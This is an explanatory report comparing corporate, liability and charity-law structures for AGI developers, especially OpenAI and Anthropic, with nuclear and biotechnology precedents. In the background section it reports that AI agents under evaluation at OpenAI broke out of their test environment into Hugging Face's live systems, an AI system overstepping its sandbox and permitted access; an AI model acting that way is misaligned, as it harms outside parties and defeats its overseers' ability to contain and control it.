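# Legal and organisational structures for building artificial general intelligence, compared with nuclear and biotechnology precedents

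## Background: ownership, control and liability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several companies say they intend to build it, and some have adopted unusual charters, boards and controlling bodies for that purpose. Other people would prefer that a government or group of governments build it, or at least have the power to slow or stop it. Similar arguments followed the discovery of nuclear fission and, later, of ways to splice DNA. Each ended in a different mix of public funding, safety rules and special accident law, which people now cite as precedents for AI. Judging whether these precedents fit requires some terms from company law and accident law, and a method of comparison.

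### AGI and the companies building it

Definitions of AGI vary widely. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition from international security, which describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed five levels instead of a single threshold.

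For years, Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so the definition of AGI had financial consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how that condition changed. Documents that the news outlet The Information described in 2024 tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. From October 2025, an expert panel was to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to be the end of the clause.

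A frontier developer is ordinarily a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, but legislators have preferred to define the term by a quantity they can measure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies it to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have revenues above $500 million a year. An earlier draft set that threshold at $100 million, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the increase among the concessions to the bill's opponents. The Act requires safety plans and reports but does not make developers liable for what happens downstream, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *California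 Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. Nuclear energy is the standard example, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents it as one of the clearest historical analogues for advanced AI. The same AI capability can serve both kinds of use. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a program helps both the person who wants to repair it and the person who wants to break in.

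The strongest models of late 2026 work as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026, agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models, the highest risk rating in its safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that the company then dismantled the team responsible for such ratings. In September, according to *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026), the leaders of the largest laboratories said publicly that capability was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

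Opinions differ on how to address this. At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House commitment to internal controls, outside audits and a board-level committee to review the results. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it, that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Critics want liability and legally binding regulation. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in was already under way.

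### Three questions about any developer

Three questions apply equally to a listed company, a state laboratory and a treaty organisation: who owns the developer, who can stop or redirect it, and who pays when it causes harm. The answers need not be the same people. For example, a regulator can shut a power station that it does not own, and victims of a disaster can be left to bear most of the cost instead of the owner.

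On the second question, McKee argues that control requires a human who can notice that something has gone badly wrong, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what it did. That person may be inside or outside the organisation, but must stand to lose something by failing to act. McKee also wants evidence, from use or testing, that the system can be halted. This standard is stricter than that of company law, under which it is usually enough that somebody holds the formal power.

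A corporation is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. In an ordinary company, shares normally carry a claim on the profits and a vote for the directors. The directors act together as a board, which supervises the business and can hire or fire the chief executive. Shareholders have only indirect control. They can replace the board and vote on some large transactions, such as mergers, but they cannot order an engineer to halt a training run. Some companies also issue shares with extra votes, which can let a founder with a small financial stake choose most of the board.

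Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those they serve or for a stated purpose. Care roughly means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. In a business corporation, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders, and a shareholder can sue over a breach. OpenAI wrote in its charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Humanity as a whole cannot sue, so how much such a promise matters in practice depends on whether a specific person or official has the right to enforce it.

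A nonprofit corporation has directors but no shareholders. It may earn money and own a business, but it cannot distribute profits to the people who run it. Its directors have a duty to serve its stated purpose. Because there are no owners to enforce that duty, a public official mainly does so, usually the state attorney general in the United States.

Under limited liability, shareholders can generally lose only what they paid for their shares. If a company owes its victims more than it has, the victims divide its assets and generally cannot claim the rest from its shareholders, even if the shareholder is a rich parent company. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold shareholders liable, but founders have wide freedom to keep a company thinly funded. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) found that Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, set no minimum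 capital for new corporations at the time.

### Who pays for harm

Accident law relies mainly on two rules. Under negligence, an injured person must prove that the defendant took too little care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful.

A court can find that someone took too little care even if they took as much as everyone else. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo put at risk without it. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI safety standards may already carry some legal weight, since a court can use them to decide what reasonable practice is.

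The party that is liable may not be the one that finally pays. An indemnity is a promise by one party, often a government, to cover another's liabilities. An insurer makes a similar promise in return for a premium. Indemnities and insurance protect victims only up to the amount promised, and both can weaken the liable party's incentive to be careful.

That reason is already weak for a firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Similarly, a firm with $10 billion in assets that risks causing a $100 billion loss can pay at most $10 billion before it is bankrupt, so it will weigh the danger as if the loss were a tenth of its actual size.

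Shavell uses a simple model to show this. Let x be the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a firm whose assets y are smaller than L, and which cares only about its average outcome, minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore takes less care than is best for society.

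A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the liability rule. Suppose the $10 billion firm has a 1% chance each year of causing the $100 billion loss, and a safety measure costing $80 million a year would halve that chance. The measure would reduce the expected loss by $500 million a year, far more than it costs, so society would benefit from it. Under strict liability, however, the firm's own expected payment would fall only from $100 million to $50 million. The firm would reject the measure because it costs more than this saving.

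If the rule is instead negligence, and a court would count the measure as reasonable care, adopting it frees the firm from liability altogether. That is worth the full $100 million, so the firm goes ahead. On these figures, a firm needs $8 billion in assets for the measure to be worthwhile under negligence and $16 billion under strict liability. Shavell proves more generally that negligence leads firms to take proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. But if the measure cost $200 million, the firm would refuse under either rule, at a net loss to society of $300 million. A careful firm also pays nothing under negligence for the accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to consider whether it should be in the business at all.

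Firms in this position are also reluctant to insure. If the $10 billion firm bought cover for the whole $100 billion, nine-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that it would otherwise leave to its victims. If the law made insurance compulsory, the firm would bear the full expected cost of its activity. Whether it would also take more care depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may skimp on training because the policy protects the $200 million it would otherwise risk losing.

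The other remedies also have drawbacks. Requiring a minimum level of assets keeps out firms that cannot pay, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that it can also keep out firms whose activity is worthwhile. Safety regulation forces a firm to take particular precautions but does not make it pay for the remaining risk. Lawmakers can also extend liability to a parent company or threaten managers with prison. In an earlier paper, Shavell treats all of these remedies as imperfect and suggests that a combination would work best.

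A defendant can also escape liability because nobody can identify it or prove that it caused the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that this "disappearing defendant" problem reduces a firm's expected payment in proportion to its chance of escape, whereas limited assets cap what the firm pays. A measure that would cut the damage from an accident from $100 billion to $50 billion is worth nothing to a firm with $10 billion, because either accident would ruin it. For a firm that could pay in full but that victims would trace only half the time, the same measure would reduce expected liability by $25 billion.

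### Five tests of a precedent

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, and so are criticisms of them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. The differences these works mention most often are that AI software is intangible, progress is fast, private industry leads development, monitoring is difficult and there is no agreement about the risks. Hatz argues that a comparison can still be useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. On that view, overall resemblance matters less than whether the conditions that made an old rule work are present in the new case. Five conditions come up repeatedly.

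An authority that controls a scarce physical input can control what people make from it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training an AI model to enriching uranium because advanced chips, like uranium, are hard to produce and could potentially be regulated. One limit of this comparison is that a finished model, unlike enriched uranium, is a file that people can copy.

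Like reactors, the largest data centres are hard to hide, but detecting violations also requires knowing what they are computing, which is much harder to see. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer might split a training run among several computing providers, much as people split bank transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. A developer using its own computers would avoid checks at the providers altogether. Hatz also reports a more hopeful analysis by Mauricio Baker, who thinks the problem could become no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop and still has gaps.

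A government can bargain with five firms and inspect them in ways it cannot with five thousand. The number of actors depends on the activity. Few companies can train a frontier model, but anyone with suitable computers can run or modify one whose trained parameters are public.

A state that owns a project can give orders without passing a law, and a state that is the main customer can write safety conditions into its contracts. The United States government built the first atomic bombs itself, but private companies lead in AI, so the state has to find another way to control them.

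An insurer needs some idea of the largest possible claim, and a victim needs to know whom to sue. A legal cap limits what the liable party pays but, as Kierans and colleagues note of the American cap for nuclear accidents, does not reduce the possible damage. California's Act defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, with no upper limit.

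Nuclear weapons and nuclear power can differ on these tests. Kierans and colleagues use only civilian nuclear power, accepting the criticism that weapons involve centralised control and physical constraints that AI lacks. Biotechnology varies even more, since it includes both vaccines with batch numbers and microbes that can reproduce after they escape.

| Test | Nuclear energy | Biotechnology | Frontier AI |
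|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Yes: enriched uranium and plutonium | Mostly no: common equipment and living material that reproduces | Partly: advanced chips for training, but finished models copy easily |
| Detectable violations | Often: large sites and radioactive material | Rarely: small laboratories, and no inspectorate under the Biological Weapons Convention | Partly: large data centres are visible, their computations much less so |
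| Number of actors | Few states and licensed operators | Thousands of laboratories and firms | Few frontier developers, very many users and modifiers |
| State as owner or main customer | Yes at the start; private operators came later in some countries | Major funder of research and buyer of vaccines, seldom the owner | No: mainly private capital and commercial customers |
| Losses bounded and traceable | Usually traceable to one site; very large, with legal caps on payment in many countries | Vaccine injuries are limited per person, though cause can be hard to prove; an escaped organism may be neither bounded nor traceable | No clear upper bound; cause may run through developer, modifier and user |

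## What company charters require of directors

In American company law, a corporation's charter is its certificate of incorporation, the document its founders file with a state to create it. It sets out the company's purpose and its classes of shares. In Delaware, it can also change what directors must aim for, though finding someone who can enforce this is often much harder. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, by contrast, is a statement of principles, which has legal force only where a binding document adopts it.

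An ordinary Delaware board already has wide freedom. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake. A board can delay a product for safety reasons or give money to charity, as long as it can connect the choice to the company's long-run interests. A court may intervene when the board openly puts another aim ahead of those interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two men who controlled the classified-advertising site Craigslist had adopted a takeover defence to protect its culture of public service. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the defence because directors of a for-profit corporation could not pursue that aim at the shareholders' expense.

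Founders who want to go further have two main options. One is a limited liability company, which is governed mainly by a contract among its members. Delaware lets that contract change the managers' duties almost freely. OpenAI's commercial arm used to work this way. Its operating agreement, quoted in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025), put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". The other option, which Delaware has allowed since 2013, is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholder returns against other interests.

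### Delaware's public benefit corporation

*Public Benefit Corporations*, a short subchapter of the Delaware Code, sets the rules for PBCs. A PBC's certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost any positive effect on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

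The board must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the certificate. The statute doesn't weight or rank these, but a certificate can rank them, and OpenAI's does so for one class of decisions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI says the certificate must require directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues. This duty is much stronger than the default, but its scope depends on what counts as a safety and security issue.

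Directors who follow a sensible process have strong legal protection. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Suppose a board reads the test results for a risky model, hears from its safety staff, and releases the model because a rival is about to release one. A court would ask only whether any sensible person could have approved the release. It would apply the same test if the board had withheld the model and lost billions.

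Delaware law gives directors a second protection against personal liability. It allows corporations to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the Delaware Code, a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. A shareholder who won such a case might get a court order changing the decision, but would therefore usually get no money from the directors.

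At least every two years, a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, reports facts against those standards, and assesses the company's success itself. Ebrahim (2026) describes the report as annual and public, but Delaware law makes both features optional, along with third-party certification. OpenAI's obligation to publish annual reports comes from its agreement with California, not from the PBC statute.

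Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balance. For a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit, so someone harmed by an AI system cannot sue under this law, even if the company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity.

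Because Anthropic is listed, its shareholders need only $2 million of stock to sue, rather than 2% of the company. Its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. At that valuation, 2% would be $35 billion, while $2 million would be about 20,600 shares. OpenAI is not yet listed, so the full 2% applies. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) put the company's value at about $800 billion in April, so shareholders would need about $16 billion of stock to sue.

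A listing therefore makes a suit far easier to bring, though not necessarily to win. Directors must include shareholders' returns in the interests they balance, so an investor who thinks the board has spent too much on safety can sue on the same terms as one who thinks it has spent too little.

A company can also give up PBC status fairly easily. The statute no longer requires a special vote, so the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, as with an ordinary amendment to the certificate. Founders can make this harder by adding a requirement that another party consent. At OpenAI, the nonprofit parent must agree in writing before the company changes its stated public benefit.

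### The duty to oversee legal risks

Directors of every Delaware corporation, PBC or not, must also make some effort to learn whether the company is breaking the law. The duty takes its name from *Caremark* (1996), a Court of Chancery case about a healthcare company that paid roughly $250 million over alleged kickbacks to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach the duty if they fail entirely to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. Either breach counts as disloyalty, so the company cannot excuse the directors from damages.

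These claims are very hard to win because the shareholder has to show bad faith, and a badly designed system is not enough. But courts have become more receptive where safety is central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee, schedule or procedure for hearing about food safety. Two years later, the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes.

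I think the case law supports a narrower duty for the board of a frontier AI developer than a duty to monitor catastrophic risk.

Directors' duty of oversight covers compliance with the law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Delaware Court of Chancery declined to extend it to ordinary business risk. A catastrophe that no existing rule addresses may count as business risk and so fall outside the duty, however severe it is.

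Safety legislation can extend directors' duty to oversee legal compliance to AI safety. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises a company that breaks its own. A board with no means of checking compliance would then look more like Blue Bell's. But the company writes the framework, so it influences how much the duty covers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework applies to models it uses internally, while the narrower framework it published in May 2026 to comply with the law largely covers models released to outsiders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI. On that reading, the oversight duty is weakest for this kind of incident, although directors who learned of repeated break-ins would be on notice of legal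 trouble under other laws.

Even a successful suit does not compensate the public. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so damages go to the company and cover only its losses. The shareholder does not have to meet the PBC ownership threshold, because the claim does not concern the balancing duty.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

General company law was not written with AGI in mind. OpenAI's Charter was meant to fill one gap by addressing the worry that developers close to AGI would race each other and skimp on safety. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements.

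This leaves most of the hard questions open for directors. The Charter does not name anyone to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious or to estimate its chances of success, and OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to find that no rival qualifies. The rival would also have to accept the help. An agreement under which one leading company stops competing with another could also draw antitrust scrutiny.

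The promise once had a clear legal footing. When OpenAI (2019) set up its for-profit arm, it announced that the new entity's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the Charter's aims. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation came first, even if they lost their entire stake. The company was also willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to advance those aims.

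It is less clear whether the promise still holds. *Our principles* (2026), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does not repeat it. Altman says, much more vaguely, that he expects periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais reads the document as the end of the commitment.

That conclusion seems premature. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, two months later. Delaware's attorney general required the new PBC to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission, as a condition of not opposing the restructuring, according to Delaware News (2025). California's agreement also describes them as the principles the PBC will use, and neither side can end that agreement alone. A blog post does not cancel these undertakings. But a judge asked to enforce the promise would have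 little specific wording to apply, because it refers only to a "typical" condition that "might" apply. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise and to explain what it has done to prepare.

### Limits on profit

A second device limits what investors can gain. In 2019, OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated at the time that an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

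In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said the cap on investors' returns would help share the benefits of AGI and would remove the incentive to capture value without limit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". The cap removes that incentive only for gains beyond it. An investor whose stake has grown tenfold still profits from further growth until the stake reaches a hundred times its original value, so a cap this high does little to reduce the ordinary pressure to release products quickly.

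Later investors had lower caps, which they negotiated individually. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post about how the terms worked. But The Economist reported in 2023 that a change to the company's rules would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the $1 billion ceiling in the example would double in under four years.

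OpenAI's 2025 restructuring removed the cap on investor returns and gave the nonprofit an ordinary equity stake, which Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The nonprofit now benefits if the company is moderately successful, whereas under the cap it might have received little. But it gave up its claim to nearly all the returns if the company is extremely successful, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

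O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a commitment that any AI company could adopt without changing its structure. The company would promise, well before it had a serious prospect of enormous profits, to donate part of them for the benefit of humanity. The amount depends on annual profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profits within its band:

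| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

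World product is now roughly $120 trillion, so payments would begin at annual profits of about $120 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, earned about $132 billion in 2025 and would owe only around $120 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to share-offering documents cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026). Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and this pledge does not depend on reaching a profit threshold.

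The legal argument for the clause depends on signing early, because courts judge a corporate gift by what it was expected to cost when the board approved it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this with stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable then and eventually yielded over $5.3 billion before tax. They assume that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of the $5 trillion outcome and would then pay $488 billion every year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 57% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. By my arithmetic, those assumptions give a little over $1 billion, which is still tiny compared with the eventual payments. A company that signs once enormous profits look likely would have a weaker argument, though a PBC could also cite its balancing duty.

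One objection to a windfall clause is that governments should tax windfall profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, but a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can cross borders more easily than tax revenue does. They are less confident about preventing evasion, because a company could use accounting to shift profits out of reach, or refuse to pay, and careful drafting solves only part of that problem.

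### Legal forms in late 2026

Among five prominent American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic are PBCs. Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that it had dropped that status by May 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026.

| Developer | Legal form | What directors must serve | Who chooses most of the board |
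|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit parent | A balance of interests, but only the mission on safety and security | The nonprofit, OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed since November 2026 | A balance of interests | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet and its shareholders | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders hold about half the votes |
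| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | The company and its shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | SpaceX and its shareholders | Elon Musk, through majority voting power |

### Whether the PBC form compels anything

Lévesque compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, despite their different structures, all three favour financial interests when interests conflict. The statute allows this. The board decides how to weigh the interests, how to measure success and what to report, and almost nobody outside the company can challenge its decisions.

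In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War on February 28. Both companies were Delaware public benefit corporations with missions to benefit humanity. That legal form allowed either choice, so it cannot explain why they chose differently.

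The wording of the mission may matter too. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" when it restructured. The removal is less worrying than it would be if only the balancing duty bound its directors, because the separate rule on safety and security decisions covers much of what the word did.

Defenders reply that permission is valuable. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the PBC form lets a board pursue profit and a mission together. Anthropic's founders believe that safety and commercial success go hand in hand. If the founders are right, an ordinary board could make most of the same decisions and justify them as good business, so the PBC form matters more when safety and profit conflict.

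The sale of a company is the clearest case. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. This slightly overstates the duty, since Delaware courts have let boards reject generous bids when they believed the company was worth more. But an ordinary board that has decided to sell for cash must seek the best price it can get, while a PBC's board could take less from a buyer it trusted with the technology.

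The public benefit corporation form gives directors who want to pursue the public benefit a defence they would otherwise lack, but it does little to make unwilling directors pursue it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The outcome will then depend heavily on who appointed the directors, and at OpenAI a nonprofit appoints them.

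## Control by a nonprofit parent: OpenAI

A charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial business, and those directors hire the chief executive. The charity has no shareholders, and its directors fill vacancies on their own board, so control starts with a small group of people whom nobody outside the charity elects.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the charity, Delaware's because OpenAI incorporated there and California's because the charity operates and holds assets there. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". An attorney general cannot run OpenAI or pick its directors, but can investigate the Foundation's directors and take them to court if they neglect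 its mission. The attorneys general therefore influence the company only through the charity, and they largely lose that influence over any matter where the charity gives up its own power.

### The chain of control since 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that did its own research. In 2019 it created a partnership, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors. The nonprofit controlled the partnership through a managing company it owned. Investors had a right to a limited share of the profits but no vote on who ran the business, so the nonprofit's board had the final say on all decisions, including safety and pricing.

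OpenAI transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the for-profit side, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026), a ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, and in January 2023 agreed to invest another $10 billion. It also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained growing rights to sell products based on OpenAI's models. In February 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that aimed in part to remove the nonprofit from "formal control".

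In December 2024, OpenAI publicly proposed that the company run itself while the nonprofit funded work in areas such as health and education. OpenAI backed away from this plan after talks with the attorneys general, and Taylor (2025) announced the final version in *Built to benefit everyone* in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds the company's Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint its directors.

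OpenAI's *Our structure* lists ownership at completion in October 2025 as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. The Foundation's stake was then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant for additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. A tax filing valued the stake at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, plus $26.8 billion for rights to more shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That report, from December 2026, still used the 26% figure.

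These percentages matter less for control than they would in an ordinary company, because the Foundation keeps its right to appoint directors even if new shares dilute its 26%. Other shareholders can remove directors, but the Foundation would still choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that removal takes a two-thirds vote and that the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, removal at the October 2025 stakes would have required nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, it would require just under four-fifths.

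### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The original structure had its most serious test on November 17, 2023, when four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They did not need the consent of Microsoft or any other investor. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the decision for OpenAI and found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

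Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest, and Microsoft offered jobs to both him and Altman and to any staff who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Reuters reported that investors were considering suing the board. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Altman rejoined it the following March.

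The investors had little legal leverage because they had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns. The employees had much more leverage in practice, since they could resign together and might have left the nonprofit in control of a company with almost no staff. Microsoft could make that threat credible because it had the computers, the money and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, as they were due to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

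The board's legal power to dismiss Altman was not enough to keep him out, and the 2025 restructuring did nothing to reduce the employees' leverage. A nonprofit might still be able to overrule its company in other circumstances. OpenAI's board gave employees very little explanation and went through two interim chief executives in three days. Directors with clear evidence of a specific danger might have kept more of the staff on their side. Employees may also accept a delayed product more readily than the loss of a leader they support.

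### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. OpenAI signed a memorandum of its commitments with the California Attorney General, and Delaware attached very similar conditions to its statement of no objection.

| Subject | Commitment | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The nonprofit, as holder of the Class N shares; the attorneys general, if the nonprofit's directors neglect or misuse the power |
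| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors consider only the mission | The attorneys general; the nonprofit, by replacing directors; possibly other shareholders, since the rule is in the company's certificate |
| Halting a release | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including a halt | The nonprofit, through a contract with the company; the attorneys general, if the committee neglects its duty |
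| Overlapping boards | Within a year, at least two nonprofit directors do not sit on the company's board | The attorneys general |
| Notice | The nonprofit gives California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's control or mission, or to weaker Class N rights | California's attorney general; Delaware's has a separate right to advance notice of significant governance changes |

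Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the California memorandum, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes about it. Employees, users and the wider public cannot enforce it, although the mission is supposed to benefit all of them.

The nonprofit could also give up its control voluntarily. Its right to appoint directors lasts only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and the memorandum lets its board decide whether to keep them. California's attorney general would receive 21 days' notice of a change of control and could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine it, but could not veto it. To block the change, the attorney general would probably have to persuade a court that the nonprofit's directors were breaching their duties, and 21 days is a short time to prepare such a case.

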